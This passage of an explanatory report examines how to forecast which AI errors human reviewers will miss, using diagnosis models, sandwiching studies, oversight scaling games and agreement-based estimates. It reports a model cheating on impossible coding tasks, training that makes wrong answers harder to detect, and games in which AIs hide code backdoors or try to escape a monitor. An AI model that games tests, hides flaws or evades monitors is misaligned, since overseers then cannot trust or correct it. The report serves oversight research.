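If the statisticians do no better than their colleagues, the last row becomes unlikely. The verdicts give no way to distinguish the other four rows. Liu and colleagues describe a similar problem, where two skills are impossible to tell apart if they always occur together. This is an extreme case of that problem, because two skills that nobody has are always absent together.

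Asking more people from the same population won't help. Gu and Xu's theorem on when a test can determine DINA's slip and guess rates assumes that every skill profile occurs. *Identifiability of Hierarchical Latent Attribute Models* (2019) studies populations in which some profiles never occur, for instance because people can learn one skill only after another. In such populations, some tests can't determine the matrix.

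People who lack a skill don't always answer at random, so the word "guess" can mislead here. For an experiment on AI advice, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested 30 two-choice questions on 90 students. Average accuracy was 47%, but only 19% answered one question about a canoe correctly, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers had designed the questions to be difficult, so such a low figure is probably unusual. Where it does occur, adding reviewers makes the majority verdict less accurate. If 11 people each had an independent 19% chance of being right, their majority verdict would be right about 1% of the time.

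The most direct fix is to find a few people with the missing skill, even if only for calibration. If two specialists each judge ten errors, their 20 verdicts are enough to estimate a slip rate of 10% with a standard error of about seven percentage points. But on a superhuman task, such people may not exist. *Confirmation bias* (2026) reanalyses earlier experiments that seem to get around this problem and concludes that human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

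Another repair is to split the task into parts that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues think this is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true of research. Splitting also increases false rejections. Suppose reviewers check ten-step proofs one step at a time, catching 80% of flawed steps and wrongly rejecting 5% of sound ones. If they reject any proof with a rejected step, they would catch at least 80% of the proofs with a flawed step, but they would also reject about 40% of entirely sound proofs. They could still miss a mistake in how the steps fit together.

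Reviewers could also answer "I don't know". If nearly all of them did, the organisation would have a clear warning that a skill was missing, without estimating slip or guess rates. But *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who see an AI's advice become less willing to give that answer, even when the advice is wrong and they earn more for being accurate. That study's AI was almost always wrong by design, so the effect might differ with a more reliable one. Before showing reviewers the AI's output, an organisation could ask them whether they feel able to judge the task.

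### When more skill means more mistakes

*A Survey of Models for Cognitive Diagnosis* (2024) describes the common assumption of monotonicity, that the chance of a correct response never falls as skill rises. This assumption is built into the Rasch model, and DINA imposes it by requiring 1 − s to be greater than g. Without an assumption of this kind, an analyst could not treat catching errors as a sign of skill.

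The chess study found a few common positions in which stronger players blundered more. Something similar could happen in review when a person knows enough to recognise a standard method but not enough to see why it fails in a particular case. In an invented example, an AI uses a standard statistical test on medical data, but a fact about the disease makes the test invalid. People who know no statistics are wary of the analysis and reject it 40% of the time, while statisticians are reassured because they recognise the test. In the table, the four groups are assumed to be equally common.

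| Reviewer has | True catch rate | DINA's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither skill | 40% | 32% |
| Statistics only | 15% | 32% |
| Domain knowledge only | 40% | 32% |
| Both | 80% | 80% |

DINA gives everyone who lacks a skill the same catch rate, so its forecast for the statisticians is twice what it should be. The statisticians are also the reviewers most likely to receive a statistical analysis.

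G-DINA, which allows a separate rate for each combination of skills, can represent the reversal. It writes the catch rate as a sum, where each skill counts as 1 if the reviewer has it and 0 if not:

P(catch) = 0.40 − 0.25 × statistics + 0 × domain + 0.65 × statistics × domain

The negative coefficient shows that statistics alone makes reviewers worse. An analyst who restricts the model to positive effects will miss this. DINA's rule that 1 − s must exceed g also hides the harm if nobody has both skills and statistics is the only listed requirement. The closest fit the rule permits gives everyone a catch rate of about 32%, which suggests that statistics makes no difference.

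Finding such a reversal takes a lot of data. If ten statisticians and ten people with neither skill review a single error, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 19 percentage points, nearly as large as the true difference of 25. Pooling ten similar errors reduces the standard error to about six percentage points, if the verdicts are independent.

*Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2022) argues that standard diagnosis models may describe people poorly when they have only partly mastered a skill. Its alternative in effect averages the rates of correct answers for having and lacking each skill. If full mastery helps, partial mastery helps less, so the model can't represent cases where a little knowledge does harm. The model also has stricter test requirements. *Identifiability of Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnostic Models* (2026) proves that a test can support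 such a model under conditions that include having, for each skill, several questions that require only that skill. A well-known fractions test with 20 questions and eight skills doesn't meet these conditions, because only three of its questions require a single skill, though the model might still work there.

It is uncertain how often partial expertise makes people worse reviewers, because the evidence on confidence conflicts. In *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, participants judged 12 claims about vaccine efficacy and p-values. Those who got seven right had an average confidence of about 80 out of 100, although guessing would get about six right. *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence* found that people became more confident that they could land a plane after watching a three-minute video of a pilot doing it. However, *The Dunning–Kruger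 effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* found that people who scored poorly on a knowledge test were not overconfident. Better scorers were more confident, but their confidence also distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones more clearly. None of the participants were checking an AI's work, and overconfident people don't necessarily catch fewer errors.

Studies of AI advice do show skilled people scoring worse, but the reason is that they reject correct advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and novices evaluated tutoring with an AI's suggestions. The novices followed more of the wrong suggestions but had higher overall accuracy, because the experts rejected some of the right ones. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), experts in competitive question answering also erred towards distrust, missing a chance to benefit from the AI 3.9% of the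 time and being misled by it 1.7% of the time. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites similar findings in radiology, where experienced doctors are more likely to ignore correct advice, especially if it contradicts their first diagnosis.

Signal detection theory can describe this pattern without any loss of skill. In an invented case, the AI is right 90% of the time.

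| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | Overall accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 20% | 2% | 90.2% | 1.2 |
| Expert | 50% | 10% | 86.0% | 1.3 |

A model fitted only to overall accuracy would estimate lower skill for the expert, although the expert catches two and a half times as many errors. The two reviewers differ mainly in how readily they reject outputs. Fitting wrong and right outputs separately, as described earlier, avoids this mistake, so an analyst should do that before concluding that skill itself makes reviewers worse at verification.

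Experience with a particular AI may not help reviewers either. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people answered questions, discussed five of them with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer, and could then change their answers. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, with no reliable difference between them. Reviewers will rarely get such feedback on a superhuman task, so long experience with an AI may teach them little about when to doubt it.

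An organisation can look for misplaced confidence by comparing how sure reviewers say they are with how often they are right on items that have a trusted answer. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* uses an index of average confidence minus average accuracy, so a reviewer who is 80% confident on average and right 55% of the time scores 25 points. If the index is highest among reviewers with moderate knowledge, the analyst should check whether they also catch fewer errors than reviewers who know less or more.

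### Errors that survive training

An output's text doesn't change, so we can reasonably treat its difficulty as fixed for a given group of reviewers. Forecasts for new outputs need the stronger assumption that their errors will resemble those people have already judged. Training on human approval undermines that assumption because it discourages the errors reviewers notice and leaves the rest.

Suppose an AI makes 100 errors. Reviewers catch half of them 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. Each round of training removes exactly the errors they catch.

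| | Easy errors (90% caught) | Hard errors (20% caught) | Average catch rate | Errors that pass review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 55% | 45 |
| After one round | 5 | 40 | 28% | 32.5 |
| After two rounds | 0.5 | 32 | 21% | 25.7 |

A forecaster who assumed that reviewers would still catch 55% of errors after the first round would expect about 20 of the 45 remaining errors to pass. About 32 do, even though no single error has become harder to catch.

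A forecaster who could tell the easy errors from the hard ones could still predict the catch rate, because the rate within each group hasn't changed. But the recorded features never capture everything that makes an error hard. Suppose reviewers catch half of the hard group 35% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, and no feature separates the two halves. The group's catch rate then falls from 20% to 17% after one round, because the surviving errors are harder on average than the original errors with the same features.

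Real training changes a model's general behaviour instead of deleting particular errors, so it might also remove errors that nobody noticed, or introduce new ones. In an early experiment, Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training on human feedback could make a language model's wrong answers harder for people to spot. Zhou, Xu and colleagues' finding that stronger models make less detectable errors is consistent with this, although their verifiers were language models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of automatic checkers used in training, concludes that whether a model can learn to exploit a checker's error matters more than how often the error occurs, and that checkers' errors shift as the model improves.

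Bowkis and colleagues extend this concern to the use of AI agents for AI safety research. Under the plan they examine, each generation of agents helps assess whether the next is secretly pursuing its own goal. They argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

Researchers can't safely test a powerful AI by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they have to use indirect tests and judge what the results mean. People make systematic errors in these judgments. Agents trained on the judgments will repeat the errors, and reviewers with the same flaws will miss them. Human researchers make such mistakes too, but training for approval concentrates the agents' errors where reviewers are weakest.

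Agents may also make "alien mistakes", which don't resemble human ones. In one of the paper's examples, an agent gives a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the AI being tested, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. A reviewer may not think to look for such a mistake, even if it is easy to fix. Agents can also produce far more research than people can read carefully.

Science often corrects its errors eventually. Physicists widely believed in the ether, a substance that supposedly carried light, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't count on eventual correction, because a mistaken assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

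Alien mistakes are a particular problem for a forecast because no past verdicts cover them. If reviewers catch 60% of familiar mistakes but only 5% of alien ones, and a fifth of a new model's mistakes are alien, reviewers will catch 49% of its mistakes overall. The forecast would stay at 60% until somebody discovered the alien ones.

Another problem is that even accurate forecasts for individual outputs don't show how likely the outputs are to be wrong together. Suppose a conclusion rests on ten AI-written reports, each with a 10% chance of a fatal flaw that reviewers missed. The chance that all ten are flawed is one in ten billion if the flaws are independent, but it could be as high as 10% if all ten reports rely on the same doubtful assumption.

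The argument is plausible but mostly theoretical. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. They cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, but this shows that models misbehave, not that reviewers miss it. No published experiment seems to have measured whether errors that look less human are harder to catch, and some might be easier to notice because they are strange.

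The basic fix is to measure reviewers again whenever the AI changes. Exam boards compare tests from different years by repeating some questions, and an organisation could do the same by reusing a secret set of planted errors with every version of its AI. If reviewers do as well as before on the planted errors but worse on newly found natural ones, the errors have changed rather than the reviewers. The set should keep the same mix of error types, because the experts in *EduPanel* caught 51% of planted false positives but only 40% of planted false negatives. With 50 natural errors from each version, a fall in the catch rate from 55% to 28% would be almost three times its standard error, but finding those errors requires an answer key.

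Another approach is to plan for human errors without knowing where they will occur. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from AISI, considers a debate in which one AI, Alice, argues that a statement is true and another, Bob, tries to refute it, while people answer questions. If people are wrong on at most a small share ε of the questions, the rules could let Bob replace their answers on any share ε of the questions. Alice would then win only if her argument held up wherever the human errors fell.

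It is hard to decide which questions to count when measuring how often people are wrong. People might get 1% of everyday questions wrong, but trained debaters could ask mostly questions from that 1%. One reader also objected that, for some statements, all the relevant questions make up less than ε of the total, so Bob could replace every useful answer. The protocol doesn't require knowing which questions people get wrong, but it does require a reliable upper limit on their error rate.

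### When developers train on the forecast

A developer who can predict which errors reviewers will miss could use the predictions to improve training. The safest way is probably to use them to choose who supplies the training judgments. In the example with 100 errors, suppose a forecast identifies the outputs with hard errors and the developer sends them to experts, who catch 70% of those errors. After one round, 5 easy and 15 hard errors remain, or 20 in total instead of 45. The experts also missed those 15 hard errors, so the developer would need a new forecast for the remaining errors.

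A developer could also tell the model how reliable each judgment is. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) attached a description of the evaluator to each training example, then described an ideal evaluator when using the model. In one experiment, a small model learned to say whether a user's sum was correct, with rewards that partly favoured agreeing with the user. Each description stated how easily the evaluator was swayed. When asked to satisfy an evaluator who couldn't be swayed, the model accepted 22% of wrong sums on average, compared with 48% for a model trained without the descriptions. Six of the nine training runs succeeded.

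In the other experiment, training on politically slanted articles with correct labels produced a model that was even-handed 65% of the time, compared with 50% without labels. The original model had scored 82% before this training, so the labels prevented only part of the damage from the slanted articles. The labels were also exact, because the researchers had created both the slant and the suggestible evaluator, while a forecast of human reliability would contain errors. Harris and colleagues warn that someone could misuse the method to train a model for weak oversight.

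*Can we trust the judge?* proposes using a model of people's biases to help train an AI critic to look for and point out flaws that a human judge might overlook. The paper does not show how well this works.

The riskiest option is to reward a model for outputs that the forecast rates as easy to check. This might encourage clearer work, but it would also train the model to score well on the forecast, whether or not its outputs are easier to check. Language models' predictions of how hard people find medical questions had a correlation of about 0.44 with actual difficulty. At that correlation, and assuming normal distributions, outputs predicted to be two standard deviations easier than average would really be only about 0.9 standard deviations easier. Training could widen this gap by favouring outputs that the forecast wrongly rates as easy, which would make the forecast least accurate for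 the outputs it had helped to shape.

A developer can guard against this by keeping some verdicts and planted errors out of training and using them only to test the forecast. If predicted catch rates rise during training but catch rates on the reserved items don't, the model is learning to raise the predicted rates without becoming easier to check. The reserved set has to include new errors from the current model, with answers that don't come from the same reviewers.

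## Forecasting when nobody has the correct answer

On a superhuman task, experts can't supply the correct answers. Planted errors still provide an answer key, but only for errors that somebody knew how to make. For the rest, an organisation can instead measure reviewers on easier tasks that experts can score, extrapolate from weaker AI systems to stronger ones, infer error rates from how often judges agree, or test outputs against something that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

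### Ordinary people as stand-ins for experts

Sandwiching, which the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, recreates the problem in a setting where somebody still knows the answers. Researchers choose a task on which an AI is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the AI without help from the experts, who score the results at the end. The ordinary people are in a similar position to experts working with a superhuman AI, except that somebody can count their mistakes.

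Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using two sets of multiple-choice questions with existing answer keys. One set came from specialist exams. The other covered 5,000-word stories that participants had only five minutes to read. Participants could question an AI assistant however they liked.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
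|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| People with the AI | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The study was small, with results from four people on each task. Bowman and colleagues dropped a fifth person from each group because that person did better alone than the AI did. Participants learned the right answer after every question, which nobody could tell them on a superhuman task. Even with this feedback, they were overconfident. When a group's combined confidence reached its maximum of 99%, the group was right 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories.

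*Confirmation bias* gives a less encouraging explanation for the exam result. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answers to the rest. In the transcripts, they were right more often after short conversations than after long ones, and most often when they hadn't consulted the assistant at all.

That strategy could account for the whole gain. Suppose people know 43% of the answers and guess among four options on the rest, for a score of 57%. If they instead accept the AI's answer whenever they don't know, and it is right on 57% of those questions (its overall score without special prompting), they score 75%. They would correct 43% of the AI's errors without evaluating any of its arguments. The same strategy would correct none of the errors of an AI that knew everything they knew.

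The transcripts don't prove this explanation, because hard questions also lead to longer conversations. The explanation also doesn't fit the stories, where people couldn't know the answers in advance and the length of the conversation made no clear difference. Some participants working with the stories asked the AI for a quotation and looked for it in the text, which gave them a way to check its answers.

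After the reanalysis, the same researchers ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer from memory. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In the first experiment, 192 people answered two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people using it were right only 69%. Those who first read the model's arguments for both answers reached 73%. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

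In the second experiment, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and researched each question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. The half of the participants who also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up scored 73%, and the rest scored 74%. According to the longer version of *Confirmation bias*, ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also scored 73%.

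On average, the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Many took the absence of contradicting evidence as support, and one described having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". How much support it gives depends on how good the search is. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research never appears to contradict a right answer. If research exposes one wrong answer in five, finding nothing should raise the 75% only to 79%. If it exposes four in five, finding nothing should raise it to 94%. Reviewers therefore need to estimate what share of wrong answers they catch before they can tell how much more confident to be when they find no errors.

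These experiments used laypeople, simple kinds of help and models that are now old, so better methods might succeed where these failed. Sandwiching is most useful to a forecaster as a trial run, in which an organisation predicts which errors non-experts will miss and experts then score the predictions. A forecasting method that fails this trial is unlikely to work on a superhuman task, and one that passes could still fail there because catching errors in that task may take skills that nobody in the trial had.

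### Extending a curve to stronger AI

Sandwiching usually tests one gap in ability between the overseer and the AI. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested many gaps and fitted curves to the results. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to get past it. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them. In Debate, a judge chooses between two models arguing for opposite answers. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects the code. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company.

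Each model gets an Elo score, the kind of rating chess players have, for each of the two roles. The overseer's chance of success is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

where G is the overseer's score and H is its opponent's. This is the Rasch formula in different units, with the opponent's strength in place of the output's difficulty. An overseer 400 points behind succeeds 9% of the time.

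Engels and colleagues then compared these scores with each model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. They expected scores to be flat for models too weak to play, then rise steadily with general ability, and finally level off once models play as well as anyone can. A simple counting game showed this pattern. In the oversight games, scores for the two roles often rose with general ability at different rates.

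| Game | Overseer's score as general ability rises | Opponent's score as general ability rises | Projected success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The last column comes from extending the fitted lines to an AI 400 points above the overseer in general ability. It assumes nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step must succeed, so three steps with an 80% chance each would all succeed 51% of the time. Engels and colleagues used the number of steps that gave the best odds. The result for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

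Human reviewers don't become more capable with each new AI, so a forecast for them depends mainly on how quickly the AI gets harder to oversee. On the rising part of the line,

log-odds of success = A − 0.0058 × m × gap

A is the log-odds when the reviewer and the AI have equal general ability, and m is how many points the AI's game score rises per point of general ability. In the next invented example, reviewers succeed 80% of the time against an AI of equal ability.

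| Gap in general ability | m = 0.5 | m = 0.7 | m = 0.5, levelling off at 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 69% | 64% | 69% |
| 400 | 56% | 44% | 56% |
| 800 | 29% | 14% | 56% |
| 1,200 | 11% | 3% | 56% |

With 100 trials at a gap of 200, the standard error is about five percentage points, so the data could barely distinguish the two slopes. But at a gap of 1,200, the two slopes' forecasts differ by more than a factor of three. Data from gaps below 400 also can't show whether the line will level off, and Engels and colleagues assumed for their projections that it wouldn't.

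Extending a curve is justified only if the same relationship holds for systems outside the data. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) discusses two requirements, predictive validity (a measure predicts later results) and external validity (it works for other subjects and settings). A written intelligence test may work well for people but wouldn't measure a dog's intelligence, because dogs can't read. To test its curve, an organisation could fit it to older AI systems, then predict reviewers' catch rate on the newest one before scoring their verdicts. If the curve is accurate across several steps of about 100 points, it is reasonable to trust it for another step of that size but not for a jump of 1,000.

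The game results also show how a curve can measure the wrong thing. Stronger models won Backdoor Code more often because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no harder for the overseer to catch. A catch-rate forecast based on the overall win rate would therefore predict a decline that the data don't show. *Confirmation bias* points out that the questions in Debate stayed equally difficult, so stronger judges may have done better because they already knew the answers. No judge would already know the answer on a superhuman task.

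The measure of general ability may also fail. Chatbot Arena scores depend on people's votes, and people who can't tell which of two answers is right can't reliably vote for the more capable model. An organisation would need a measure based on tasks with known answers, at least until AI systems solve all those tasks.

### Estimating errors from agreement

If several reviewers judge the same outputs, an analyst can estimate the reviewers' error rates without an answer key. The usual method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, is a latent class model. It assumes that every output belongs to one of two hidden classes, right or wrong, and that reviewers err independently within each class. The analyst finds the error rates and the share of wrong outputs that best reproduce the reviewers' verdicts.

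Suppose three equally skilled reviewers judge 1,000 outputs.

| Reviewers who reject the output | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of outputs | 589 | 232 | 110 | 69 |

The model predicts these counts if 20% of the outputs are wrong and each reviewer rejects 70% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones. It predicts the same counts if 80% of the outputs are wrong and each reviewer rejects 10% of the wrong outputs and 70% of the right ones. To rule out the second possibility, the analyst has to assume that reviewers reject wrong outputs more often than right ones. This assumption is safe for experts doing familiar work, but it may be false on a superhuman task.

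Mistakes that reviewers share are a more serious problem. In another batch, 20% of the outputs are wrong. Half of the errors are obvious, and each reviewer catches 90% of them. The other half are so convincing that reviewers can't tell them from correct outputs and reject 5% of each.

| | Latent class model's estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs that are wrong | 10% | 20% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 47.5% |
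| False-rejection rate | 5% | 5% |

The model fits the verdicts perfectly but classifies every convincing error as correct. Adding more reviewers of the same kind would make the estimates more precise but no closer to the truth.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025, revised 2026) shows how large such mistakes can be in practice. Seven language models each judged the same answers to reasoning questions ten times under each of three prompts, producing 52,500 judgments in total. Human labels served as the answer key for testing the estimates.

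Each model tended to give the same verdict on an answer every time, right or wrong. If ρ is the correlation between two such verdicts, n of them carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.8, ten verdicts are worth 1.2, and no number of repeats is worth more than 1.25. On the easier of the two question sets, where about half of the answers were right, ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81.

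The standard latent class model treated this consistency as accuracy. It underestimated the sum of the two error rates in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set, by a median of 31 percentage points. Its 95% intervals for the share of wrong answers accepted never contained the true value.

Zhang and Martinez propose a beta-binomial version, which lets answers of the same class differ in how likely the judge is to accept them. It adds one parameter, ρ, and almost always requires at least five verdicts per answer. On the balanced data, its intervals for the share of wrong answers accepted contained the true value about 90% of the time, but they were 53 percentage points wide on average, compared with four for the standard model. Without an answer key, the verdicts provided little information about the error rates, and the standard model's narrow intervals had obscured this uncertainty.

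Different people should agree less closely than repeated runs of one model, so a human panel may provide more information. But the new version can't detect the convincing errors in the example, because the standard model already fits those verdicts perfectly. It also fails when a judge is systematically wrong. In seven of the 42 combinations, all on harder questions without a reference answer, the judge accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. In those cases, the model tended to rank wrong answers as more likely to be right.

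When Zhang and Martinez revealed trusted labels for 10% of the answers, the average error in the estimated share of right answers fell from 27 percentage points to four in those seven cases, and from 12 to three in the others. They had chosen the labelled answers to match the overall mix, so a random sample would help less. The labels did not make the model better at identifying which of the remaining answers were wrong. An organisation could use this method to estimate how many errors are getting through, but would need another way to find them.

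Disagreement between reviewers sets a minimum for their average error rate. When one reviewer accepts an output and another rejects it, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 20% of outputs, their average error rate is at least 10%, whether or not their mistakes are correlated. Agreement doesn't set a maximum, because two reviewers who always agree could be wrong every time.

### Checks that don't depend on opinion

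A formal proof lets people accept a result without following the argument for it. A person or an AI writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the ones before. People still have to check that the theorem as written matches what they meant.

In September 2026, OpenAI's AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for about 90 years. They proved that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI released a written proof and a version in Lean, which a computer can check (OpenAI, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). The written proof is more than 95 pages long and would take even specialists a long time to check. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the computer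 check gave mathematicians confidence in the result on the day it came out.

The remaining human task is much smaller. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, states the problem in four versions, and OpenAI's system established the two that amount to a disproof, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). A mathematician has to confirm that the Lean theorem matches one of these versions, with the same equations and conditions on the fluid and the force acting on it, and also check the definitions in the code. If the code's definition of a smooth force allowed sudden jumps, Lean could accept a proof of an easier theorem that didn't solve the problem.

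Mathematicians can make mistakes in this task, but specialists can do it, so the forecasting methods apply again. An organisation could take formal statements it knows are correct, change a condition or definition in them, and measure how often reviewers notice.

The computer check doesn't extend to the written proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the written proof differs from the Lean version. One lemma in the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean results need five and are therefore weaker. Elsewhere, both a bound and the argument for it differ. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and don't claim that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that it still needs ordinary peer review.

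They also gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of a true statement and asked for a Lean version. The proof factorised x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT produced a Lean proof with the right factors, which passed the check. Anyone who concluded from this that the original proof was correct would have accepted a wrong output. The organisation therefore has to decide whether it is reviewing the theorem or the explanation, because readers who want to learn from the argument or reuse a lemma rely on the explanation.

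Tests are easier to produce than proofs but cover only the cases that somebody tries. In the Backdoor Code game, a model's sabotage of a program counted as a success only if the program passed all its original tests and still gave a wrong output on an input the model chose.

An organisation can check predictions, designs and treatments against later outcomes, but it usually sees outcomes only for the outputs it accepted. Suppose reviewers accept 900 outputs and reject 100, and 30 of the accepted ones later fail. If all the rejected outputs were wrong, reviewers caught 77% of the wrong outputs. If only 40 were wrong, they caught 57%. To find out, the organisation would have to try a random sample of the rejected outputs, where that is safe. Outcomes also depend partly on luck, so a single success or failure may be weak evidence of whether the AI's advice was good.

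Whether an outside check is available depends on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | Outside check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem with a precise statement | Formal proof | Whether the statement and definitions are the intended ones |
| Software with a precise specification | Formal proof, or tests | Whether the specification covers everything that matters, and what the tests leave out |
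| Prediction or engineering design | Later outcome, or a trial | Whether to act before the result is known, and how much was luck |
| Legal argument or policy advice | Only for parts, such as quotations and calculations | Whether the reasoning and the conclusion are sound |
| Assessment of whether a powerful AI is safe | Indirect tests | Whether the tests say anything about situations too dangerous to try |

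In the last two rows, an organisation can still separate out the parts it can check by computer or against a source document, which leaves reviewers more time for the rest. But it cannot directly score their verdicts on whether the whole argument is sound. To forecast how often those verdicts are wrong, it has to rely on sandwiching, extrapolation or agreement, and all three could miss an error that every available judge finds convincing.
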